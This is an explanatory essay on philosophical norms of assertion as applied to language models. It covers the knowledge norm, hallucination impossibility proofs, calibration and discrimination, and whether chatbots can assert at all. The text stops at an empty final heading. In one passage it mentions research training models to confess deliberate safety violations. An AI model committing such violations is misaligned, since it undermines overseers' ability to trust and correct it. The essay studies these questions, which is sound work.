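# Norms of assertion for language models that must sometimes be wrong

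## What is a norm of assertion, and why do fallible machines strain it?

A norm of assertion is a rule about what epistemic position a speaker needs, such as knowledge or good evidence, to claim something properly. The idea grew out of oddities in ordinary talk. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. In 1996 Timothy Williamson proposed that it sounds absurd because a speaker may assert only what she knows. Much of the later literature is about whether this standard is too high, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* surveys that literature.

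Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, bring a new kind of speaker into that debate. They answer questions in declarative sentences that give no source or level of confidence. Some of those answers are false but often read exactly like the true ones.

### Assertion and its neighbours

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, to assert is to claim that something is the case. A speaker can also utter a sentence without asserting it. Someone who says "if it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" but only supposes that it is. A witness who quotes the accused, or a clerk who reads a letter aloud, repeats sentences without claiming that they are true. Such exceptions usually come with a cue, such as an "if", a reporting verb or a visible sheet of paper, because in English an unqualified declarative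 sentence counts as an assertion by default.

Guessing is harder to distinguish from assertion, because a guess also presents its content as true in some sense. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) describe a game-show contestant who admits that she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began but, when the host tells her to guess, answers, "The war started in 1760." They count her answer as an assertion because they treat all communicative uses of declarative sentences as one class, and they know of no way to divide it that doesn't already presuppose different norms. John Turri, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, does divide it, placing conjecturing, asserting and guaranteeing on a scale where each act demands more credibility than the one below it.

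The narrower usage of "assertion", which excludes guesses, is the useful one for language models. Everyone watching a quiz show knows that the contestant is guessing, but a chatbot can guess at a date without any indication that it is a guess.

### The candidate norms

Four proposals cover most of the range.

| Norm | Rule | Must the claim be true? | Must the speaker believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
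| Knowledge norm | Assert p only if you know p. | Yes | Yes |
| Justified-belief norm | Assert p only if you believe p with justification. | No | Yes |
| Reasonable-to-believe norm | Assert p only if it is reasonable for you to believe p and you assert it at least partly for that reason. | No | No |
| Weak norm | Assert p if you believe p, in the everyday sense of "think". | No | Yes, but modest confidence may be enough |

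The third rule comes from Lackey (2007), who argues in *Norms of Assertion* that speakers sometimes assert what they do not know without being open to any relevant criticism. Her rule does not require belief, so a teacher who privately rejects evolution may still teach it based on the evidence. The weak norm comes from Mandelkern and Dorst, and it is weak because of how they understand belief. Suppose Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that John will bring Indian food tonight and divides the rest among three other cuisines. He can naturally say that he thinks John will bring Indian, and on their view he can just as well say flatly that John will. Philosophers have also defended rules that are not in the table, including one that requires only truth and one that requires certainty.

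All these rules concern only epistemic standing. A well-founded remark can still be cruel, and a lie can be the right thing to say if it saves a life. An assertion that breaks one of these rules is still an assertion.

Philosophers dispute whether there is one such rule. Some let the standard vary with the context, and Herman Cappelen denies that "assertion" picks out any kind of act that people need to recognise. Peter Pagin points out that chess players rarely disagree about the rules of chess and consult a rule book when they do, whereas philosophers trade intuitions about assertion and remain divided. Others treat knowledge or truth as a standard of success. On that view, a false answer fails to meet the standard, but the speaker has not necessarily done anything forbidden.

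### Breaking a norm without blame

People often break rules without deserving blame. Kelp and Simion's *Criticism and Blame in Action and Assertion* gives small children and compulsive people as paradigm cases. In the standard example for assertion, the speaker has no such limitation. A friend asks whether you have any pets, and you say you have a cat at home, unaware that thieves took it an hour ago. Your answer is false, so you did not know it, and under the knowledge norm you should not have asserted it, but it would be strange to blame you.

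Defenders of the knowledge norm reply that you broke the rule but have an excuse. In Keith DeRose's terms, an assertion has primary propriety if it meets the rule's condition, and secondary propriety if the speaker has good reason to think it does. Yours had only secondary propriety. An assertion can also have only primary propriety. If the rule required only truth, a cat owner who said she had no pet, meaning to lie and unaware of the burglary, would comply by luck and deserve no credit.

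Critics find this distinction too convenient. They argue that if a reasonable belief that one meets the standard is enough to make speaking appropriate, then that belief *is* the standard, and the norm should be one of justification. The distinction also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because we can't tell from an intuition about a case whether it concerns primary or secondary propriety, so either side can explain away an awkward one. Both sides agree that the excuse covers only a speaker who had good reason to think this particular claim was appropriate. That is different from having a good general record, and the difference matters a great deal for machines.

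### How a language model arrives at an answer

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The program picks one, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. Nothing in this process checks the answer against the world unless the developers attach a search engine or a database.

Developers usually build a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust it to give high probability to the text of a huge corpus, which produces a base model. In post-training, they reshape its behaviour, partly to reduce falsehoods.

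Predicting text well and stating truths are different goals. Kalai and Vempala (2023) show this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews called it divine. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" works as intended, but a model that composes such sentences unprompted will produce mostly falsehoods, because there are far more possible lunches than actual ones.

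People usually call a plausible falsehood from a language model a "hallucination". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and give an example. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, in day-month form and only if known. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want to reserve the word for *confident* errors, meaning wrong information given without appropriate qualification. "Possibly 15 June" would then be a mistake but not a hallucination.

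### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers can compute a confidence score for a model's answer, for example from the probabilities the model assigns to it or from how often the model repeats it when asked again.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Among all the answers to which it gives a confidence score of 70%, a calibrated model gets 70% right. Discrimination is the ability of the score to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model can be calibrated without discriminating. In the simplest case, given by Yona and colleagues, a model attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is zero because true and false answers get the same score. Kalai and Vempala give an equivalent example of a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day.

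A model can also be badly calibrated even though its confidence scores separate its correct answers from its errors. If it gave 52% confidence to every correct answer and 51% to every error, anyone who had noticed the pattern could sort its answers without a mistake.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the studies that Yona and colleagues review, values for realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

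That is well above chance, but a model at that level can't avoid most of its errors without also withholding many correct answers. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that errs on 25% of questions. To bring its errors down to 5% by declining to give its least confident answers, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones, or about 390 of the 750 it would get right in 1,000 questions. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still around 28%, and it drops below 5% only from about 0.95 upwards, which is higher than any method they found achieves on questions of this kind.

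### What the impossibility results prove

Could a better model simply stop producing falsehoods? Several proofs bear on this, and two of them have titles more sweeping than their theorems.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats both a model and the truth as computable functions from questions to answers, where each question has exactly one right answer. By the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

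The proof is a diagonal argument, the device Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. We list all the training states of all the models in some computable collection, and we list all possible questions. We then define the right answers so that the answer to question 0 differs from the one state 0 gives, the answer to question 1 differs from the one state 1 gives, and so on. Every state on the list is then wrong at least once. If we instead make the right answer to each question differ from the answers of *all* the states up to that point, every state is wrong infinitely often. The argument also works on a single model, because its successive training states already form such a list.

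The proof starts with the models and then constructs a truth that contradicts them. The theorem therefore shows that no model can learn every computable truth there might be, not that any model must be wrong about capital cities. Xu and colleagues reply that the formal world is part of the real one, and they list natural problems to which the limit applies. A model whose running time grows only polynomially cannot write out all strings of length n over a two-letter alphabet, since there are 2ⁿ of them, and no computable model can settle every question of entailment in first-order logic.

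They also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that the theorem does not cover systems that draw on outside knowledge. Nor does the proof give a hallucination rate, since it does not establish how often anyone would ask the questions on which a model must fail. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues for both claims in its title, and the diagonal argument does not rule out the second.

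Kalai and Vempala give a rate of hallucination for arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch, which no one can work out from a rule. They call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with that probability in natural text. This calibration concerns what the model generates, not any confidence score. With high probability, a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data.

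If each item is removed from the training data in turn, the remaining data lacks it exactly when it occurred once. The share of items that occur once therefore estimates how much of the next batch of text will be new. A calibrated model has to give that much probability to things it has not seen. Unseen falsehoods far outnumber unseen truths, and the model has no way to tell them apart, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

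Kalai and Vempala warn against reading this as a proof that hallucination is inevitable. Post-training can reduce hallucination, though it makes the model less calibrated. The argument also gives no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic or about facts that appear many times.

*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, May 2026) shows that, within the same framework, giving up calibration would not be enough to prevent hallucination. The paper defines innovation as giving any nonzero probability to statements outside the training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, since the framework counts all its training data as true. Conversely, a model that innovates also hallucinates, with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, where K is the maximum number of facts and |U| the number of unseen statements. If facts amount to at most a thousandth of the unseen statements, that probability is at least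 99.9%. Das and Srivastava therefore claim to have "almost" characterised hallucination. The only way to rule out hallucination completely is never to go beyond the training data, and collecting more data does not help a model that continues to innovate.

This clean result depends on the strong assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact. That assumption suits birthdays but not sums, where a model that has learned the rule can be right about a case it has never seen. The framework also defines truth only as membership in the source of the data, and Das and Srivastava acknowledge that feedback on outputs might reduce hallucination while innovation continues. In a modest experiment, they trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews and found that the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that human and machine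 judges rejected as reviews.

Kalai and colleagues extend the older result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Birthdays are their running example. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects the person to the date. Let *s* be the number of people whose birthday the training data gives exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Then, with probability at least 99%,

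error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ measures how far the model is from calibration at one particular threshold. Suppose s is 20% and N is 100 million. The second term takes off about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half. A base model with δ near zero will therefore get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong, even though its training data contained no errors. The bound is also nearly tight: they describe an efficient algorithm that is perfectly calibrated and errs on only about 20%. Einstein's birthday is safe, because it appears everywhere. The trouble comes from people whose date of birth surfaces once, in an obituary, since their number indicates how many others the data missed altogether.

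The argument depends on δ, which pretraining pushes towards zero but which need not stay there in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Anyone could combine a question-and-answer database with a calculator to build a system that answers the questions it covers and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be a badly calibrated model of human text. Kalai and colleagues argue that real products keep guessing partly because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance.

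So the proofs leave silence open as an exit. What silence costs depends on discrimination, which none of these theorems measures.

### Three things "cannot guarantee the truth" might mean

People often sum this up by saying that a language model cannot guarantee the truth of its answers, but that statement combines three claims, and one could be true while another is false.

To say that a language model must sometimes be wrong may mean that no single answer it gives is certain. As Kalai and Vempala observe, this is trivially true of any model that gives every string of text some positive probability. It is also true of a cat owner talking about the cat. If lack of certainty made an assertion improper, ordinary statements like the cat owner's would be improper too.

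Saying that a model "must sometimes be wrong" may mean that some of its answers will be false. A model that is 99% reliable on each of 1,000 independent questions will make about ten errors on average, and its chance of making none is roughly one in 23,000. The impossibility results concern this sense of the phrase, each under its own conditions. People are in the same position. Mandelkern and Dorst imagine a gala with 98 accepted invitations, where each guest is 99% likely to turn up; the chance that all 98 do is only 37%. The host can have excellent grounds for expecting each guest and still think it likely that someone will stay away.

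Saying that a model must sometimes be wrong may also mean that it cannot tell which of its answers are false. This does not follow from the fact that some are. A model could err on one question in ten and add "I'm guessing" to exactly those answers. Its errors would then mislead hardly anyone.

The theorems don't establish this third claim. In their framework, Das and Srivastava assume that nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones, and they leave open whether a model can distinguish what it has seen from what it is making up. A model needs only that second ability to say "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday.

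Yona and colleagues offer this claim as an empirical conjecture about models that answer factual questions without tools. Besides the AUROC figures, they cite errors that models make with high internal confidence, and an attempt to train models to confess their faults, which worked for deliberate safety violations but did not carry over to hallucinations. On this evidence, current models have a signal that partly separates their errors from their correct answers but leaves many of them mixed together. "Cannot tell which" is a fair description of that limit, but it is too strong if it means that models have no signal at all.

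That mixture strains a norm of assertion because each rule in the table sets a condition on the speaker's relation to a single claim. Suppose a model has two birthdays to give, one correct and one invented, and has much the same internal confidence in both. If it states both plainly, it breaks the knowledge norm at least once and cannot tell where. The cat owner's excuse would require a good reason to trust the false answer, and any reason the model has for trusting that answer also applies to the correct one. If it withholds both, it suppresses a truth that might have been proper to assert. It is unclear how a speaker can follow a rule about each of its claims when it cannot reliably tell which of them satisfy the rule.

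## Can a language model be subject to a norm of assertion at all?

A norm of assertion is a rule about what a speaker may claim, so it applies only to speakers. A bathroom scale that shows the wrong weight is faulty, but we don't criticize it for making a claim without enough evidence. If a language model is more like the scale than like a person, the puzzle of how it could follow such a norm doesn't arise.

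*The Polite Liar* (2025) holds that the norm binds the model directly. In its example, a model without access to a calendar tells a user, "The meeting is at 3 PM." The sentence has the force of an assertion, so it presents the model as well placed to make the claim. Because the model has nothing to back the claim up, it violates the same norm as a person who invents a time. But this argument infers that the model is subject to the norm from the form of its sentence. A talking clock announces the time in the same form, so the argument would make the clock subject to the norm too.

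*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) gives better reasons for taking the idea seriously. People keep using chatbots because the answers are informative often enough, so informing people is plausibly part of what the answers are for. Chatbots also ask questions, give warnings and tell stories, and a falsehood that worries us in an answer about history doesn't worry us in a story. When a user challenges a claim, a chatbot will usually defend it, explain it or take it back, much as a person who had asserted it would.

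Williams and Bayne set out four objections to this. Assertion may require understanding one's own words. It may require beliefs and intentions, and philosophers dispute whether models have any. It may require the ability to reason about other minds, which is why *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) denies that models perform speech acts of any kind. The last objection concerns the norms themselves. Peter Pagin holds that nobody can assert unless the norm of assertion is in force for that utterance, just as nobody can play chess where the rules of chess are not in force. If he is right, we can't establish that a model asserts before settling whether the norm binds it.

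### Having something to lose

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn 2025) sets two requirements for a speaker to be subject to a norm of assertion. The speaker must produce outputs with a descriptive function, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function if its job is to say how things are. The sentences of a base model don't have this function, since pretraining only makes them likely continuations of a text. Developers can then fine-tune the model for correctness, or for "groundedness", meaning support from sources. A model trained this way may acquire the function of producing true or informative sentences, so Butlin and Viebahn allow that it may meet the first requirement.

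The second requirement reflects their view of assertion as a social practice governed by norms. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, similarly takes such a norm to be a rule that people embrace and enforce. Williams and Bayne explain that, under this requirement, a speaker is open to sanction only if listeners track its credibility, it is sensitive to that tracking, and losing credibility is bad for it. Users can track how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings arguably makes some models sensitive to those judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see no sense in which losing credibility is bad for a model, because it has no interests.

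An example from Butlin and Viebahn suggests that training does not punish a model for false answers. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People monitor it and it responds to their complaints, yet it seems wrong to say that they sanction it or that its readings are assertions. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests, and they find little reason to think current models do either.

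The verdict therefore rests on a notion of interests that they don't fully explain. It may also exclude too much. Williams and Bayne point out that losing credibility isn't bad for a very young child in any robust sense either, although children do learn to assert.

### Assertion by degrees

Suppose a toddler is asked what she did today and answers "zoo!" Williams and Bayne think there is no clean answer to whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, just as there may be no fact about whether a child who manages a few hesitant steps can walk. They call such a speaker a proto-asserter, meaning that she has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only in part. A toddler may say "dino!" at the right pictures with a very confused idea of what a dinosaur is. She doesn't guard her reputation for accuracy, but she can learn from correction when an adult tells her that the animal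 is a rhinoceros.

On Williams and Bayne's account, chatbots are also proto-asserters, but with a different profile. A blind person can partly grasp the concept of red from how people reason with it, and a model trained on text may understand many words in a similar way. The model's ability to reason about other people's minds is brittle, and it meets two of the three parts of the sanction condition. Williams and Bayne think such mixed results are what one would expect from a partial speaker, while Butlin and Viebahn conclude that chatbots don't qualify as asserters.

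Some philosophers deny that there is any such halfway state. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel compare asserting with promising and betting, and doubt that anyone can do these things to a degree. The category may also be too broad, since the self-calibrating thermometer meets the same two parts of the sanction condition. Williams and Bayne answer that the thermometer lacks nearly everything else, since it can't explain or defend a reading or switch to another way of using language. They say that if an engineer added those abilities, the intuition that the thermometer isn't even a proto-asserter would weaken.

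They also hold that a chatbot's behaviour fits the norms of assertion well enough to suggest that its algorithms implicitly encode them. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a relevant experiment in *Assertion and Belief*. They gave twelve models sentences built on Moore's paradox, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether what the speaker, Robin, said made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do. In another version, Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet at a teacher's request, and acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't. For a harmless control sentence, the rises were 6 and 15 points. Most of the models, then, treated reading aloud differently from asserting.

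The researchers then asked each model what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, which situations could have led her to say a given sentence. In one situation, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. Most models answered that she would say it wasn't safe, which is consistent with a norm of asserting only what one believes. A listener who assumed that Robin spoke this way would not expect her to say "It's safe, but I don't believe it." Yet many of the models, when asked to interpret that sentence as a listener, answered that she might say it. With reasoning switched on, they accepted the paradoxical sentence in 27% to 58% of the situations where their own predictions of what Robin would say ruled it out, depending on the model family.

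Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. The test concerned an imaginary person, Robin, rather than the models' own answers, and larger proprietary models may do better. Still, the result weakens the inference that a model grasps the norm because its conversation is well-behaved.

Even if a model had that grasp, the theory of proto-assertion would leave open how much responsibility a partial speaker bears for what it says. Adults correct a toddler partly because she will grow into a speaker who takes full responsibility for what she says, but there is no guarantee that a chatbot will develop in a similar way.

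### What we owe a speaker

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a negative conclusion by asking what people owe to a chatbot. The argument starts from Paul Grice's account of conversation as a joint activity in which each person contributes what its purpose requires. A cooperative speaker needs what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give the other person's conversational goal its proper weight and to act accordingly. For example, if you ask me when the train leaves, I try to give you the right time.

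Respect of this kind calls for respect in return, because someone who benefits from it without reciprocating is free-riding. You owe me an apology or an explanation if you walk off while I am in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still answering. So, the argument goes, the chatbot had no discursive respect for you, because otherwise you would owe it some. It is therefore not a cooperative speaker, and it can't assert, because to assert is to exercise the ability to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do when all goes well.

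Almotahari accepts the obvious reply that a sufficiently reliable model would pass on knowledge whether or not it respected anyone, but compares such a model to a clock or an animal's signal, from which we can also learn. The same answer applies when Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion if an employee makes it but not if a computer produces the same words over the same loudspeaker. Passengers may learn the gate number either way, but only the employee vouches for it.

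This verdict depends on a deliberately narrow use of "assertion". Almotahari agrees that very young children assert in the everyday sense, and by that standard chatbots may assert too.

The inference from what we owe a model to what it is disposed to do is also open to doubt. Almotahari grants that an adult can show discursive respect to a small child without the child owing any back, because the adult does most to keep the exchange going. Someone could say the same of a chatbot that patiently answers questions, and then our freedom to close the tab would not be evidence about whether it is disposed to get things right. Almotahari also suggests that we owe models nothing because disrespect can't harm them. That makes the argument depend on interests, as Butlin and Viebahn's does.

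### Characters in a game

On the fictionalist view, a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning, so a norm of assertion has nothing to govern. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from theories on which words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions, the conventions she follows, or the right causal links between her words and the world. Chatbots appear to meet none of these conditions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the same conclusion by arguing that models lack the necessary intentions.

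People learn things from chatbots, and most users are not deluded about what they are dealing with. Mallory explains this as make-believe, with the 1960s chatbot ELIZA as the first example. ELIZA generated a therapist character called DOCTOR. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he thought the program induced delusions. Mallory argues that if she had believed DOCTOR was an artificial person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night, and compares her instead to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

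People can learn facts through pretence. If someone tells you that Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot, you can locate the town by imagining Italy as a boot. Similarly, a person who asks Siri when a film starts pretends that Siri answers, and learns the time. If the answer is false, a fictional character has made an improper assertion within the pretence, but nobody has actually asserted anything, so Siri can be criticised only as an unreliable instrument.

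Mallory treats pocket calculators in the same way and sees no deep difference between them and chatbots, except that a chatbot makes for a more convincing game. Williams and Bayne find this hard to accept, because a chatbot seems closer to a human speaker in substance and not just in appearance. Mallory also concedes that some people are not pretending. Someone who argues with a Twitter bot believing it is a person is mistaken, and the fiction does not explain what that person is doing.

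### Speaking for the company

On the proxy view, a chatbot makes assertions for the people or companies behind it. In a similar case from Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. She says the words, but he is making the request and is responsible for it. The proxy view works well in some cases. If you order chocolate through Alexa and get socks, Amazon owes you the apology. If a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines, as in an example from Green and Michel, the department is responsible for each fine.

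General-purpose chatbots fit the pattern less well. The father knows what he wants his daughter to say, but when a chatbot invents a birthday, nobody at the company has written or approved the sentence. Williams and Bayne add a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who only reads out a script is a conduit, and chatbots do far more than that. A proxy who is free to interpret, such as a spokesperson, makes her own assertions about what her principal thinks. A chatbot in that role would need all the capacities required to make assertions itself, and the proxy view was attractive because chatbots lack those capacities.

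In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that the proxy view also leaves no one answerable for a particular false answer. When I tell you that the bank is open on Sunday, I owe it to you that this is true, and you are the one who can demand an explanation if it isn't. Löhr imagines an advanced Alexa that adapts to its owner over a year and whose manual warns that it will make mistakes during that time. One day it wrongly says that the sun is shining. Amazon would have to answer for racist remarks, or for a product that still got things wrong after the year was up. But Amazon neither controlled nor foresaw this sentence, and it never promised that every sentence would be true. The owner can complain about the product but can't hold anyone responsible for the false claim.

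Löhr thinks we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to cover the chatbot or admit that we have no words for what it is doing. Löhr prefers the first option.

The imaginary Alexa makes the case look stronger than it is for many products, since a company that fixes a model's weights before release can't claim that the device is still learning. Courts and legislatures can also make companies pay for the harm that false answers cause, but paying for harm is different from vouching for a claim. A company may know that nine in ten of its chatbot's answers are correct without having any view about a particular answer. If it endorses them all in advance, it vouches for claims it has never considered, and a norm of assertion sets a condition on each claim.

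### Faulty answers without a guilty speaker

Neri Marsili suggests that philosophers disagree about machine assertion because they disagree about what asserting requires. In the ArgLab talk abstract *Neri Marsili on "Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI"*, he proposes to apply each conception of assertion to machines and see how far their outputs satisfy it. A chatbot's plain answer does fairly well if asserting means presenting something as true, but badly if it means intending that a listener recognise one's intention to inform her. This pluralism explains why each side finds its own verdict obvious. But to tell whether anybody broke a rule when a chatbot gives a false answer, we still need to know which sense of "assertion" the rule applies to.

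Part of her complaint holds whether or not a language model can be subject to a norm of assertion. Ichikawa (2024), in *Prescriptive and Evaluative Norms of Assertion*, examines a distinction from Kelp and Simion's book *Sharing Knowledge*. A prescriptive norm determines whether an assertion is permissible, and an evaluative norm determines whether it is good. On Kelp and Simion's evaluative norm, an assertion is good if, under normal conditions, it tends to give its hearers knowledge of what it states. This standard comes from the function of assertion, just as the standard for sweaters comes from theirs, so a sweater that doesn't keep its wearer warm is a poor one even though no rule has been broken.

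So we can assess an output by a norm that its producer cannot follow, provided that the norm is evaluative. Meeting Butlin and Viebahn's first requirement is enough for this kind of assessment. If fine-tuning gives a model's answers the function of describing the world, a false answer does not perform that function, even if the model can't be sanctioned and has asserted nothing.

Prescriptive norms are harder to apply to language models. Kelp and Simion derive the knowledge norm from the function of spreading knowledge. They argue that because people dislike criticism, a rule that exposes them to it for asserting what they don't know will make their assertions more reliable. This argument explicitly assumes human speakers. A model may have no aversion to criticism, but its developers can adjust it until it behaves as if it followed the rule. The rule then guides the developers and serves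 as a design standard for the model.

Ichikawa doubts that the function singles out the knowledge norm. If the aim is to raise the share of assertions that give hearers knowledge, a ban on telling people what they already know would also help, and so might a rule that *requires* speakers to share what they know. This second kind of rule matters to developers because a cautious model can also raise the share by staying silent, but it then withholds some correct answers. A standard that covered only the answers a model gives would not count the correct ones it withholds.

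### Whom the norm binds

Not all of these philosophers say whom a norm of assertion binds when a chatbot answers a question, but their positions imply an answer.

| Position | Whom the norm binds | What a false plain answer amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Direct view (*The Polite Liar*) | The model | A breach by the model if it lacked justification |
| Sanction condition (Butlin and Viebahn) | Not the model, but any person who uses it to speak for them | A failure of the output's function |
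| Proto-assertion (Williams and Bayne) | The model, in part | Something like a child's mistake, open to correction |
| Discursive respect (Almotahari) | No one | A bad signal, like the wrong time on a clock |
| Fictionalism (Mallory) | No one, except a character within the game | A fault in an instrument |
| Proxy assertion | The company or person the chatbot speaks for | A false assertion by that company or person |
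| Responsibility gap (Löhr) | The model, if we broaden responsibility; otherwise no one | A claim that no human or company answers for |
| Pluralism (Marsili) | It depends on the sense of "assertion" | A false assertion in some senses only |

A norm of assertion can serve as a design standard even if it binds no one. Developers have to decide when a model should answer plainly, and each candidate norm sets a different threshold. They can use these thresholds without first settling whether the model makes assertions. But these norms refer to what a speaker knows, believes or has reason to believe, so developers who adopt one must also choose a measurable property of the model to stand in for that condition.

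## If only knowledge licenses assertion, what may a fallible machine say?

Under the knowledge norm, a speaker may assert a claim only if she knows it. Nobody can know a falsehood, so every false, unhedged answer from a language model fails to meet the norm, whether we apply it to the model itself or treat it as a design standard. It is less clear whether the true answers meet it, because a model that answers 98 of 100 questions correctly might know all 98 answers, some of them, or none.

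### The evidence from conversation

The case for the norm rests largely on how people talk. Take Moore's sentence in the form "It is raining, but I don't know that it is." Nobody can know this to be true. She would have to know both halves, but if she knows that it is raining, the second half is false. A rule against asserting what one doesn't know therefore forbids the sentence in every situation, which would explain why it always sounds wrong. Weaker rules have more trouble explaining this, because someone can have good evidence for both halves. The oddity also disappears when nobody asserts the sentence. As Benton observes in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, we can put the same words after an "if" and they make perfect sense. (It is an open question whether language models also find this sentence odd, since Zheng and colleagues tested only the version about belief.)

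Another piece of evidence is that we can ask almost anyone who asserts something "How do you know?", even if she has said nothing about knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she can't dismiss the question by replying that she never claimed to know. "Do you really know that?" is more aggressive, and "You don't know that!" is more aggressive still. Williamson explains the progression by comparing assertion to giving orders, which also takes authority. If knowledge is what gives a speaker the authority to assert, the first response questions her authority implicitly, the second questions it openly, and the third denies it. "I don't know" is also the standard way to decline a question such as "What time is the meeting?", even though the question is about the meeting, not about what anyone knows.

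Benton revives a less familiar argument from Jonathan Adler. Suppose one player in a murder mystery says that Miss Scarlett did it or the weapon was a wrench, and another replies that the wrench was too heavy for Miss Scarlett. The reply rules out one way for the first claim to be true, that she did it with the wrench. If the claim were merely probable, the reply should make it less probable. But people hear the reply as a helpful addition and keep reasoning from both remarks together. That makes sense if they assume each speaker knows what she said.

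The best-known evidence comes from lotteries. In Keith DeRose's version, from *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996), you hold one of 20 million tickets, only one of which wins, so yours has a 99.999995% chance of losing. It still seems wrong to say "It's a loser" on the odds alone, though fine to say "It's probably a loser." A rule that required only truth or high probability would not explain what is wrong with the flat statement, since it is almost certainly true and you have excellent evidence for it. The knowledge norm does explain it, provided that the odds don't give you knowledge. Benton puts less weight on this evidence than on the rest because even some defenders of the norm don't share the intuition.

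### Rival explanations of the same evidence

All this shows at most that something is wrong with asserting what one doesn't know, not that assertion has a rule of its own. Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, explains the evidence with a general rule against acting on epistemically faulty beliefs. When Theresa May called an early election in 2017 and lost her majority, her critics could object that she didn't need a larger majority, but also that she had too little evidence that she would win one. The second objection applies to the decision as well as to the belief behind it. Suppose a tourist asks you where the station is and you say it is round the corner. You are acting on your belief that it is. If you don't know that, we can criticise your statement on the same grounds, without a special norm of assertion.

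Greenberg's explanation covers only sincere assertions, which he counts as an advantage. If you lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, it would be bizarre to object that you didn't know that what you said was true. The proposal also leaves open whether a belief is faulty because it is false, unjustified or falls short of knowledge, so the debate between the candidate norms can continue as a debate about action.

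Other philosophers accept a special norm but think knowledge is too low a standard. Jason Stanley proposed that assertion requires certainty, because "It is raining, but I'm not certain that it is" sounds about as bad as Moore's sentence. Vollet (2020), in *Certainty and Assertion*, defends a similar view, on which certainty depends on the speaker's evidence and not on how sure she feels. Otherwise John, whose favourite guru has convinced him that he is a cabbage, could properly assert that he is one. Likewise, a model's high internal confidence wouldn't satisfy Vollet's norm without evidence to back it.

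Vollet's norm is less strict than it sounds, because he thinks the standard for "certain" varies with context. A passenger who sees the runway through the window may say it is certain that the plane has landed, while a student discussing Descartes may deny that it is certain there is a table in the room. Where the standard is lower, evidence sufficient for knowledge may also be sufficient for certainty. Stanley's version, as Vollet describes it, requires the highest degree of justification.

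The lottery causes some trouble for both. DeRose finds it acceptable to say "It's quite certain that it's a loser" where the flat "It's a loser" is not. If he is right, a lack of certainty can't be what makes the flat statement unacceptable. Ordinary questions also fit the knowledge norm better. "Do you know when the meeting is?" is a normal way to ask, but "Are you certain that the meeting is at three?" is a strange way to open the subject.

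### A hundred answers

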